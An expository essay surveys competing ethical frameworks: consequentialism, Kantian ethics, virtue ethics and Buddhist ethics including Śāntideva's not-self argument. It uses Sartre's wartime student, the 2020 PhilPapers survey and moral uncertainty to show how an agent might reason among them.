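# Competing Ethical and Philosophical Frameworks and How a Reasoning Agent Can Relate to Them

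## Many ethical frameworks and no agreed way to choose

An ethical framework is a connected set of concepts, claims and methods that an agent (anyone who can act for reasons) can use to work out what matters and how to decide. Examples include consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, Buddhist ethics and, less obviously, Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, a way of describing experience that he extended to the experience of value. The oldest of these go back more than two thousand years. The frameworks agree on many ordinary questions and conflict on some hard ones, and philosophers have not agreed on one framework or on a procedure for choosing among them. Anyone who wants to reason well about what to do therefore also has to decide how to treat the frameworks.

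### What the word covers

People use "framework" for at least three different things. One is a theory of right action, which sets out explicit principles for what makes acts right or wrong. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines classic utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone, than any other act available to the agent. "Framework" is a wider word than "theory", because people can also live by ethical outlooks that do not come as principles. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Theory* (2022) summarises the philosopher Annette Baier's argument that norms in the form of virtues may be imprecise and impossible to rank, so that no system of rules could capture morality.

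The word also covers views about what morality is, which philosophers call metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* uses an early example from Plato's *Republic* to separate metaethics from normative theory. Glaucon proposes that justice is a human invention, a set of rules people adopt because each would otherwise be at the mercy of the rest. Socrates holds that justice is an eternal standard for judging any human rule. Neither position settles what justice requires. A person could side with either and think that justice means treating others with respect, or that it means promoting their happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* makes the general point that people who disagree about normative theory can agree about the status of morality, and vice versa.

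Lastly, a framework may be a method of inquiry. Bourget and Chalmers remark in *Editors' thoughts*, a commentary on their large 2020 survey of philosophers, that phenomenology can count as both a method and a tradition. A method alone yields no verdicts, and two people who use it carefully may end up with different theories. Someone wondering whether to be a Kantian or a phenomenologist may therefore not have to choose, since one can hold a Kantian theory of duty and use Husserl's method to study the experience of obligation.

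### Three kinds of disagreement

Ethical frameworks can imply different verdicts on the same case. If a doctor could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, classic utilitarianism implies that the doctor should do it, while a theory that grants the patient a right to life implies that the doctor should not.

Ethical frameworks can also agree on a verdict but differ on the reason for it. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of the effects on other people, whereas many of the utilitarian's opponents think it is wrong because one promised.

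Ethical frameworks can also differ in which question they address. Utilitarians and Kantians mostly ask what an agent ought to do, while many virtue ethicists first ask what sort of person to be.

A clash of verdicts can often be resolved, although it seems the most serious of these because the doctor cannot both operate and refrain. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion about the organs and distrust the intuition against it, arguing that human intuitions evolved for normal situations. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, change the theory, for instance by counting a killing as worse than a death from other causes. Agreement can be equally unstable, since frameworks that support keeping an ordinary promise for different reasons can disagree when the example changes slightly. The British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined a promise whose breaking would create very slightly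 more happiness than keeping it. Classic utilitarianism implies that one should break it, which Ross thought plainly wrong.

When ethical frameworks disagree about which question ethics should answer, it is hard to say whether they are rivals. Virtue ethics competes directly with other theories of right action if it defines the right act as the one a virtuous person would characteristically perform in the circumstances. But some of its supporters have resisted treating it this way, including Robert Louden, who argued that virtue ethics is better understood as opposition to moral theory than as another theory.

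### What philosophers accept

The best evidence on how far the experts agree comes from a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In October and November 2020, it invited 7,685 philosophers: regular faculty members in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and philosophers in other countries who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. One question offered three answers on normative ethics: consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences; deontology, a family of views, including Kantian ethics, on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results; and virtue ethics, which treats character as central. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,741 people answered as follows.

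| Answer | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No answer comes near a majority. About 15% of respondents endorsed a combination, which is why the first column of figures is so much higher than the second. Nearly four in ten supporters of deontology also endorsed something else, the largest such share. The 15% probably undercounts people with mixed views, because another 31 respondents wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative answer. A further 23 wrote in "particularism", the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

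The philosophers who answered the survey were not a random sample, although correcting for gender and area of specialisation changed none of the three shares by more than 2.3 percentage points. The design of the questions is a more serious problem. Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that the questions leaned strongly toward certain traditions and that the answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. About 1,430 respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities. When asked which dead philosophers they would name themselves or their work after, 238 respondents chose Aristotle, 188 Kant, 33 Husserl and six the Buddha. The survey is good evidence that analytic philosophers are divided, but almost no evidence about the merits of Buddhist ethics or phenomenology.

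Philosophers are also less divided over particular cases than the table's three-way split over theory suggests, and they lean fairly heavily one way. 63% of respondents would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it would kill one, and 13% would not. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, 56% were against pushing and 22% in favour.

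Several other frameworks have serious followings. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it would breach principles that no one could reasonably reject. Care ethics starts from relationships of dependence, such as that of parent and child, and emphasizes responding well to the needs of particular people. Confucian ethics centres on cultivating humaneness and proper conduct within roles such as child, friend or ruler.

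Moral theories, like scientific theories, can be judged against general standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several: a moral theory should be simple and coherent, it should fit our considered judgements about cases, and people should be able to apply it. These standards conflict, because simplicity favours a theory with one basic value or principle, while fit with intuition favours a theory with several. Our intuitions are also hard to reconcile with one another. Most people think it wrong to kill one patient to save five but permissible to turn the trolley, though each act kills one person and saves five. A theorist can look for a principle that separates the two cases or reject one of the intuitions, and the standards do not determine which to do.

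### A student's choice

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the text of a 1945 lecture, the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre describes a choice that one of his pupils brought to him during the Second World War. The young man could leave for England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help his mother to live. He wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother, who was quarrelling with his father, lived alone with him. She was distressed by her husband's inclination to collaborate with the Germans and by her elder son's death, and the young man was her one comfort. He understood that she would be in despair if he disappeared or died.

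The student could be sure that anything he did for his mother would help her. If he left, he might wait indefinitely in a camp in Spain on the way, or reach England or Algiers only to spend the war filling in forms in an office. Leaving would mean serving a whole nation rather than one person, but he might achieve nothing. Sartre adds that the student was hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of sympathy and personal devotion and the other wider in scope but more open to dispute. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose for himself.

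### Some basic terms

The student had two kinds of doubt. He did not know whether he would ever reach a fighting unit, which was a doubt about the facts. He also did not know how much a son owes his mother compared with his country, and better information about the road through Spain would not have settled that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this second kind of doubt moral uncertainty. In their example, Alice has £20, which would buy her a pleasant meal out or four bed nets to protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all this and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

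Credence measures such doubt as an agent's degree of confidence in a claim or theory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in a form of consequentialism, 0.3 in a Kantian theory and 0.2 in a form of virtue ethics. If she is certain that exactly one of the three is true, the numbers must add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that anyone's credences are this precise. A person can also have a credence in a single moral claim, such as that killing is no worse than letting die, so someone who has never heard of Kant can be morally uncertain in the same way.

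A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent should use when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with investing. A share's total return determines whether it is a good investment, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to predict returns. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick drew the same distinction in ethics when he wrote that the end which supplies the criterion need not be the end at which people consciously aim. Most consequentialists agree. They think people who tried to calculate the consequences of every act would often miscalculate and do harm, and that ordinary moral rules or intuitions usually serve better.

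Critics object that a criterion loses its force if agents ignore it when they make real decisions. The usual reply is that agents can still use it to choose between decision procedures and improve them. Some consequentialists reject this separation between criterion and procedure. On some subjective versions of the theory, the right act is to try to bring about the most good, so following the procedure is enough to meet the criterion. The distinction is useful when frameworks conflict, because two people with incompatible criteria may find that they should use much the same procedure, in which case their dispute will rarely affect what they do.

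Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Moral anti-realists deny this. Some regard moral values and duties as a myth, while non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude or a prescription and so is neither true nor false. (Relativists hold that moral judgements can be true, but only relative to a culture, person or framework.) In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward realism and 26% toward anti-realism.

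A realist can believe that one framework is correct even if nobody will ever find out which. An anti-realist in the student's position would face the same decision, but would need some other account of what makes one answer better than another. Credence also fits better with realism than with non-cognitivism, since being confident in a theory ordinarily means being confident that it is true.

### Strategies for handling the conflict

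Philosophers have defended seven main ways of responding when frameworks disagree. Some of them can go together.

- Commit to one framework and act on it, even without a decisive reason for preferring it.
- Assign a credence to each framework and weigh its recommendations accordingly.
- Let the frameworks vote on what to do, or bargain over it, as if each had a representative.
- Seek reflective equilibrium, by revising principles and considered judgements in the light of each other until they fit.
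- Attempt a synthesis, a single theory that keeps what is right in each of the rivals.
- Accept value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one.
- Opt for dissolution, which means giving up the demand for the correct framework as a mistake.

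## Consequentialist, Kantian and virtue ethics as guides

Consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics often recommend the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* gives the example of a person who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist will say that it follows a moral rule such as treating others as one would like them to treat oneself, and a virtue ethicist will say that it is charitable or benevolent. Such agreement has encouraged some philosophers to try to merge the three frameworks. Sartre's student is a harder case, because his mother and his country both need his help and he cannot help both.

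### Consequentialism and expected value

Act consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. To apply it, an agent lists the available acts, works out the outcome of each, ranks the outcomes without favouring anyone, and picks the act with the best outcome. The ranking requires a theory of what is good. Hedonistic utilitarians count only happiness and misery, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, notes that a consequentialist can also count inequality, coercion or betrayal as bad in themselves. Such a view still differs from ordinary morality, since most people think that each of us should avoid betraying others. A consequentialist who cares about betrayal wants as little of it as possible, and so should betray one friend if that would prevent two similar betrayals by other people.

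The student does not know what his acts would lead to, so he would have to compare their expected values. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that staying with his mother is certain to do 10 units of good. If he leaves, he has a one-in-five chance of reaching a fighting unit, which would do 40 units of good after subtracting his mother's grief. He also has a four-in-five chance of ending up in a camp or an office, where he would achieve nothing and her grief would make the outcome worth −5. The expected value of leaving is (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × −5) = 4, so he should stay. If his chance of reaching a unit were higher than one in three, he should leave.

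These figures are invented, and the student could not have found real ones. The value of 40 is especially hard to defend, because one more soldier will almost certainly not affect the outcome of a war but has a tiny chance of affecting millions of people. Still, the calculation shows what he would need to find out. It also implies that a sure benefit to one person has no special priority over a gamble to help many.

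Consequentialists disagree about whether expected or actual outcomes determine rightness. If the student took a gamble with good expected value but then spent the war filling in forms, he acted rightly on the expected-value version and wrongly on the actual-outcome version. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) uses actual outcomes but thinks his main arguments would also work with expected value.

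Rule consequentialists apply the test to rules instead of acts. On one version, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. The student would ask which rule for people in his position would work best if most people accepted it, and would follow that rule without estimating his own chances. The rule might be one that exempts a parent's last remaining child from military service. Railton objects that this could require someone to follow the ideal rules even when hardly anyone else accepts them and the result would be disastrous. Rule consequentialists usually answer by adding a rule that permits whatever is necessary to avert disaster.

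If happiness is the only value, a consequentialist's considerations cannot conflict in principle, because they all go into one sum. Railton prefers a version with several values, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy and solidarity, in which the right act contributes most to their weighted total. Any conflict then has an answer once someone has fixed the weights. To justify claims about value, Railton imagines two lives alike in all but one respect and asks which of them rational, well-informed and experienced people would prefer, though he admits that nobody fully meets that description. A consequentialist who is unsure of the weights therefore still faces much of the student's question of how far his mother's comfort counts against his country's freedom.

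### When consequentialists should not think like consequentialists

Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that people should always obey the dictates of reason, but that this does not mean they should act from consciously moral motives as much as possible. Railton builds on this idea with his "sophisticated consequentialist", who aims to lead the life that would in fact do the most good and adopts whatever way of thinking best achieves this. Railton compares this person to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly, and who plays better once he learns to care about the game for its own sake. The player still wants to win, and would have given up the new approach if his results had got worse.

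A sophisticated consequentialist may even do what she knows to be wrong. Railton describes a couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to OXFAM to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip is wrong, but he thinks Juan may have the best character available to him, since if he were less devoted to his wife he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime.

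Parfit calls this combination blameless wrongdoing. His example is Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. She thinks she acted wrongly, but it would be wrong for her to stop loving her child, so she need not think she is a bad person. Parfit doubts that she could say the same if she had saved her child's life and let several strangers die.

Parfit also argues more generally that if we were all pure do-gooders, always trying to make outcomes as good as possible, we would seldom act on the strong desires from which most happiness comes, such as those involved in loving particular people. We would also deceive ourselves, for instance by deciding that the death of someone we hated would be for the best. The result would probably be worse than if we had other motives. Parfit therefore assumes that consequentialism is indirectly self-defeating,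 but he denies that it fails in its own terms, because the theory implies that we should not all become pure do-gooders.

This argument is about what would happen if everyone changed, so it may not apply to one person. In January 1983, Parfit noted that most people would go on loving their families whatever he did, so it might be best if he avoided close ties and became a pure do-gooder. In *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*, Vinding (2023) suggests a reason that does apply to individuals, which is that other people may reasonably distrust someone who seems unable to question her own moral view.

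A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should not believe it. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. He thinks this would not refute consequentialism, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

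Sidgwick accepted a milder version of the idea. In a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he concludes that a utilitarian may reasonably want most people to reject some utilitarian conclusions. He adds that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about their belief that secrecy can make an act right. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) defends Sidgwick, arguing partly that a secret morality would explain how we can accept consequentialism and still disapprove of some of its implications.

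Critics of secrecy often appeal to a publicity condition, that people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it. Railton replies that this begs the question, since it exempts teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences. He seems right that self-effacement does not show a theory to be false. But it makes the theory less useful as a guide, because an agent who followed it successfully would end up consulting something else.

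### Integrity and the demands of consequentialism

Williams pressed a different objection in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. He argues that if only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent, including what other people do, as for what I do myself. In his first example, George, an unemployed chemist with small children, opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching it, and warns that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work more zealously. In the second, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams says utilitarians must think it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot.

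Williams thinks utilitarianism is wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He objects mainly to how utilitarians reach their answers. People build their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or a career. A utilitarian has to treat such a commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and to drop it whenever other people's projects change the calculation. Williams argues that this cuts people off from their own convictions, and so is literally an attack on their integrity. Counting the distress of giving up a commitment does not help, because anyone who sees the commitment as an amount of possible distress has already stopped taking it seriously. A utilitarian student who had built his life around his mother would still have to be ready to leave her as soon as his chances of getting through Spain improved.

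Consequentialism can also demand enormous sacrifices. Parfit says it implies that he should give away almost all his income, since most other rich people give very little to the poor. He considers a collective version, on which each person should give the amount that would be best if everyone gave it, perhaps half or a quarter of their income. But some collective theories ignore what other people will actually do, and Parfit warns that this may be disastrous. Railton thinks the demands depend on how bad the world is and what institutions exist. In a country with good publicly funded disaster relief, for example, people who dropped everything to help might only get in the way.

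The best reply to Williams is probably Railton's description of Juan, who loves Linda for her own sake but would seek to live differently if he thought his life morally indefensible. A commitment can be real without outweighing everything else. Otherwise, as Railton points out, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child. *The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, according to which a good utilitarian cares directly about particular people. These replies show that a consequentialist need not be coldly calculating. But consequentialism still implies that Juan's extra trip to see Linda was wrong, so anyone who thinks he did nothing wrong still has a reason to reject the theory.

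### Kantian ethics and the choice of a maxim

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), looks for a principle that binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. He calls it the categorical imperative and states it in several ways. According to the universal law formula, one should act only on a maxim that one can also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, such as "when I am in danger, I will run away to save myself".

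Kant applies the test to a man who needs money and is tempted to borrow it by making a promise he cannot keep. The man states his maxim: when I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to repay it, knowing that I never will. He then imagines that everyone acts on this maxim as if by a law of nature. Nobody would believe a promise of repayment, so nobody could get a loan by making one. The maxim works only if most people do not act on it, so he cannot consistently will it as a universal law. Kant objects that the man makes an exception for himself to a rule he needs others to keep, and this objection does not depend on whether a world without promises would be unpleasant.

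Some maxims could be universal laws, but nobody could rationally will them to be. Kant thinks that the human race could survive if nobody ever helped anyone else, but that no rational person can will this, because everyone may sometimes need help. Helping others is therefore an imperfect duty, which leaves people some choice about when and how much to help, while not making false promises is a perfect duty, to which people may not make exceptions just because they want to.

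The humanity formula requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set goals and pursue them rationally. The false promise violates the formula because the lender does not know the borrower's plan and could not agree to it. An honest borrower also uses the lender, but for a purpose the lender can accept.

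The result of the universal law test depends on how the agent describes the maxim. If the borrower's maxim is to make false promises only on the third Tuesday in March while wearing a green coat, everyone could act on it and promising would survive. Innocent maxims can also fail. If everyone went to the library on Tuesdays because it is empty then, it would no longer be empty. Kantians commonly answer that a maxim has to be the principle on which a person is really acting. The borrower would also have lied on a Wednesday, so the date and the coat are not part of his maxim. The library user's real plan is to go when it is quiet, and if everyone did that, visits would spread out over the week.

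This answer assumes that people know what they are acting on, but Kant thought that a hidden fear of disgrace might lie behind any apparently dutiful act. The formula may also yield less than he hoped. Allen Wood argues in the notes to his translation that, apart from supporting a positive duty of beneficence, it can only rule out particular maxims. He points out that Kant based the other fifteen ethical duties listed in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* on the humanity formula.

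### Rigid rules and conflicts of duty

Sartre was right that Kant's humanity formula could not choose for his student, but not for the reason he gave. He argued that if the student stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but risk treating the people who fought on his behalf as means, and that if he left, he would risk treating his mother as a means. But the formula forbids treating people merely as means, and Sartre left out the word "merely". Leaving would hurt the mother without using her for anything, and volunteers who fight to free France are pursuing a goal of their own, so neither choice seems to violate a perfect duty. Staying and leaving are both ways to meet the imperfect duty to help others, and Kant's theory seems to permit either. It does limit how the student may act on his choice, since he could not slip away to England after promising his mother that he would be home in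 a week.

Rigid prohibitions are a more serious problem. Kant argued in a late essay that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Most people, including many Kantians, find this implausible. Christine Korsgaard replies that the universal law formula permits the lie. The murderer assumes that the householder does not know his plans, so such lies would still work if everyone told them. She thinks the humanity formula forbids the lie, but proposes treating that formula as an ideal that people may depart from when dealing with evil. Her reply avoids Kant's appalling conclusion, but it implies that the two formulas give different answers, whereas Kant regarded them as versions of the same law.

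Kant also denied that duties can conflict. He held that only their grounds can conflict and that the stronger ground then prevails, but he gave no general method for telling which is stronger. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and passes an injured stranger on the way has to judge for herself. The *Groundwork* leaves room for this judgement, because it defines perfect duty as allowing no exceptions for the sake of inclination and does not mention exceptions for the sake of another duty. W. D. Ross, who replaced Kant's single principle with a list of duties, similarly relied on judgement.

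### Virtue ethics and practical wisdom

Virtue ethicists start from traits such as honesty, courage and kindness. Aristotle described a virtue of character as a settled disposition to feel and act appropriately, avoiding both excess and deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between recklessness and cowardice. The right amount of fear depends on the danger and what is at stake, and no formula can determine it. So people need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to deliberate well about how to live. A clever person can find the means to any goal, but a practically wise person also has good goals. Aristotle thought young people could be good at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom takes long experience.

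The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gives the best-known modern account of right action in terms of virtue. She holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the same situation. The phrase "acting in character" excludes occasions when a good person behaves unlike herself. The account would be circular if it defined a virtuous agent as someone who does what is right. Hursthouse instead defines a virtuous agent as someone who has and exercises the virtues, and a virtue as a character trait that human beings need to flourish.

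A common objection to virtue ethics is that it doesn't tell an agent what to do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* explains, it seems to offer no clear principle beyond acting as a virtuous person would, and someone who is not virtuous may have no idea what that is. Hursthouse replies that every virtue supplies an instruction, such as to do what is honest, and every vice a prohibition, such as not to do what is cruel. People can apply many of these rules without being especially virtuous, and when unsure they can ask someone whose character they admire. Hursthouse (1996) also argues in *Normative Virtue Ethics* that an adequate theory should reflect the fact that nobody acquires moral wisdom simply from textbooks.

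The student could use her rules to ask whether leaving would be brave or only vengeful, and whether staying would be devoted or a cover for fear. Sartre doubted that the student could answer such questions by looking inward. The student had proposed to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else, but Sartre thought that only staying would show that he did. Sartre was also sceptical about advice, because a student who consults a priest in the Resistance already knows roughly what the priest will say. Aristotle would have agreed that people form their characters by acting. However, a virtue ethicist asks the student to judge what his mother needs and what his absence would do to her, not to measure his love, and a sensible friend might help him with that even if the friend's politics were predictable.

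Another difficulty with Hursthouse's rules is that words like "callous" may already imply that an act is wrong. If leaving a despairing mother is callous only when it is unjustified, we cannot use the rule against callousness to decide whether it is justified. A virtue ethicist can reply that the other theories also need judgement, whether to compare a mother's comfort with a nation's freedom or to describe a maxim. This is fair, but it shows only that virtue ethics is no worse off than its rivals. Hursthouse's definition of right action also has counterexamples. A habitual liar who wants to reform might rightly keep a written record of his lies, which a fully virtuous person would never have reason to do. Some virtue ethicists respond by asking what a virtuous person would advise him to do.

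The virtues can seem to conflict, as when honesty requires telling a friend a painful truth. Hursthouse thinks that practical wisdom often shows the conflict to be only apparent, because it is no kindness to hide something the friend would want to know. But she does not assume that every dilemma has a solution. If the student's dilemma has none, two virtuous people in his position could make different choices and both act well. Each would regret the harm his choice caused and try to reduce it. The one who left might first find a neighbour to look after his mother, and the one who stayed might work for the Resistance at home.

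## Buddhist ethics as a guide

Buddhist ethics starts from suffering. The Buddha taught in northern India some 2,400 years ago, and the core of his teaching is the Four Noble Truths: ordinary life involves suffering, craving causes it, it can end, and a path of practice leads to its end. Buddhist advice therefore covers emotions, habits of attention and beliefs about oneself as well as acts. A Buddhist adviser would want to know what Sartre's student planned to do and what state of mind led him to plan it.

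### Intention, the precepts and the path

Buddhists trace bad acts to three "poisons", usually translated as greed, hatred and delusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* explains them through the sense of self: people chase whatever seems to strengthen it, push away whatever seems to threaten it, and ignore the rest.

Karma is the process by which intentional acts shape the agent's later experience, in this life or another, and its effects depend heavily on the intention. When the Buddha was dying from contaminated food, he told his followers not to condemn the man who had given it to him, because the man had not known it was contaminated and had meant to be generous. Most Buddhists have believed literally in rebirth in heavens, hells and animal bodies, though some modern teachers treat these realms as states of mind.

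The eightfold path consists of right view, resolve, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration. Speech, action and livelihood concern conduct, and the other parts train understanding and the mind. Buddhists think each part helps the others, because harmful acts disturb the mind and a disturbed mind sees things less accurately.

Lay Buddhists also undertake five precepts against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and drunkenness. Monks and nuns accept many more rules. Some of these, such as not eating after noon, bind them only because they have vowed to follow them. For acts in general, the Buddha told his son Rāhula to consider beforehand whether an act would harm himself, others or both, and not to do it if it would.

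### Early Buddhism and the bodhisattva

The early discourses survive most fully in Pali, in the canon of the Theravāda tradition of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia. Disciples passed them on by word of mouth for a century or more, so nobody can be sure of the Buddha's exact words. Most Theravāda practitioners hope to become arhats, saints who have freed themselves from craving and will not be reborn.

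Mahāyāna texts, which came later, recommend becoming a bodhisattva, someone who vows to become a Buddha in order to free all beings from suffering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva (fl. 8th c.)*, the word "Mahāyāna" at first meant this vocation and only later a separate school. Mahāyāna authors accused their predecessors of caring only about their own liberation. The charge may be unfair, since Theravāda Buddhists also cultivate lovingkindness and compassion towards all beings.

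The two groups of texts differ more clearly over breaking rules. Some Theravāda texts state that a saint would never knowingly break a monastic rule. The Mahāyāna philosopher Asaṅga allows a bodhisattva to lie to save someone's life, to steal back what a thief has taken from a monastery, and even to kill a bandit who is about to murder many spiritually advanced people. In that last case, the bodhisattva must also act out of compassion for the bandit, who would otherwise spend ages in hell for the murders.

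Both traditions teach not-self, the doctrine that a person is a changing stream of causally linked physical and mental events, with no lasting self that owns them. Buddhist philosophers add that persons exist conventionally, as a useful way of talking, but not ultimately. The Abhidharma schools, which systematised the early teachings, hold that momentary events such as a pang of pain do exist ultimately, while the Madhyamaka school, founded by Nāgārjuna, holds that nothing exists ultimately.

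### Śāntideva's argument for impartial concern

Śāntideva was an Indian monk of the Madhyamaka school who lived in the eighth century or slightly earlier. In chapter 8 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, his verse guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, he seems to argue from not-self to equal concern for everyone. Following the translation by Priest, Garfield and Jenkins in *The Śāntideva Passage* (2014), one can set out verses 90–103 as follows.

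1. Other beings want happiness and dislike suffering just as I do, so I need a reason for protecting only myself (verses 90–96).
2. It is not enough that their suffering does not hurt me. My future suffering does not hurt me now, and I guard against it all the same (verse 97).
3. I cannot reply that the future sufferer will be me, because one being dies and another is born (verse 98).
4. Nor can I leave all sufferers to look after themselves, because the hand protects the foot without feeling the foot's pain (verse 99).
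5. People favour themselves out of a mistaken sense of "I". A person is only a series of moments and a collection of parts, and such things are unreal, as an army is. So nobody owns any suffering (verses 100–101).
6. Sufferings without owners do not differ in any way that matters. If we have reason to prevent one, the reason is simply that it is suffering (verse 102).
7. Everyone agrees that we should prevent suffering, so we should prevent all of it (verse 103).

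The fifth step responds to an obvious objection to the second and third. If I drink too much tonight, I will have the hangover, not my neighbour. Even if I am not strictly identical with the person who suffers tomorrow, I am causally connected to him in a way that I am not connected to other people, and this seems a good reason for prudence. Śāntideva replies that the causal series is not a real thing that could have a hangover.

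This crucial step may not be Śāntideva's. The oldest known version of the poem lacks almost all of verses 100–113 and moves straight from the example of the hand and the foot to the idea that all beings are parts of one world. Priest and colleagues suspect that a later editor with different views added the verses on ownerless suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* considers it more likely that Śāntideva expanded the poem himself. The added verses encourage readers to give up their sense of self, rather than extend it to others as the older verses do.

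### Paul Williams's objection and the replies

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objects that selfishness does not need a real self. To put myself first, I only have to tell myself apart from someone else, and I can do that even if persons exist only conventionally. He concludes that Śāntideva's argument works only if persons do not exist even conventionally. In that case, Williams argues, there would be no bodhisattvas to relieve suffering, and the argument would destroy the path Śāntideva recommends.

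In *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Harris (2011) develops a good reply that Barbra Clayton's work suggests. Clayton compares Śāntideva's reasoning to arguments against discrimination. An employer can tell men from women, but that does not justify paying women less. Similarly, Śāntideva can admit that Archibald and I are conventionally different people and still ask why the difference should matter.

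Harris nevertheless thinks the argument fails. If the links between me and my future self are strong enough to give me a reason to care about him, they also give me a reason to care about him more than about Archibald. If they are too weak for that, it is unclear why I should care about anyone's future, including my own. Śāntideva's seventh step appeals to universal agreement that suffering is worth preventing. But most people also agree that they may favour themselves to some extent, and they probably formed both opinions while believing in lasting selves. Śāntideva uses not-self to discredit the opinion about favouring oneself but keeps the one about suffering.

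Mark Siderits tries to escape the dilemma by arguing that pain is bad whether or not anyone owns it. Either ownerless pain is bad or no pain is, and it would be absurd to say that no pain is bad. He explains the idea of a person as a device for reducing pain. For example, I am best placed to prevent gum disease in my own mouth, so it helps if I think of its future owner as me. On his view, I should give my own welfare priority only when doing so reduces suffering overall.

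Harris replies by imagining a world in which suffering occurs in flashes unconnected to any other mental event. He has no intuition that we ought to prevent it. Others may well have that intuition, since a flash of agony seems bad for as long as it lasts. Another difficulty for Siderits's version is that a Madhyamaka philosopher does not believe pains are any more real than persons. So Śāntideva would have to be borrowing a premise from his Abhidharma opponents to persuade them on their own terms.

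John Pettit defends the passage as a psychological claim. He argues that selfishness grows out of an instinctive clinging to "I", so people who lose the clinging will lose the selfishness. But as Harris points out, losing the clinging only removes an obstacle to helping others. A perfectly calm person with no attachment to herself might help everyone or no one.

Harris therefore suggests that the verses may be instructions for meditation, addressed to people who have already committed to helping all beings. When they notice selfishness, they reflect that persons are unreal, and when they become apathetic, they think about the suffering of conventional persons. This reading fits the verses' place in a chapter on meditation. It also fits a passage in chapter 9 where Śāntideva admits that the effort to help others rests on a delusion, but keeps the delusion because it helps relieve suffering.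 However, the early commentator Prajñākaramati analysed the verses as formal arguments, and Buddhists often meditate by working through an argument.

If the passage is an argument, it needs another premise besides not-self, which is that suffering is bad no matter whose it is. A person could accept that premise and still think she has an extra reason to prevent her own suffering. Not-self helps Śāntideva here because it makes that extra reason harder to defend.

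### What kind of ethics it is

Damien Keown compares early Buddhist ethics with Aristotle's. On his reading, nirvana is the human good, as flourishing is for Aristotle, and the virtues are valuable as means to it or as parts of an awakened life. His main evidence is that so much of the early literature is about character. One passage seems to contradict this reading because it describes saints as having "abandoned goodness", which suggests that people no longer need virtue once they are awakened. Keown argues that the word for "goodness" here refers to acts that lead to a pleasant rebirth. Saints are still good, but they no longer perform such acts because they will not be reborn.

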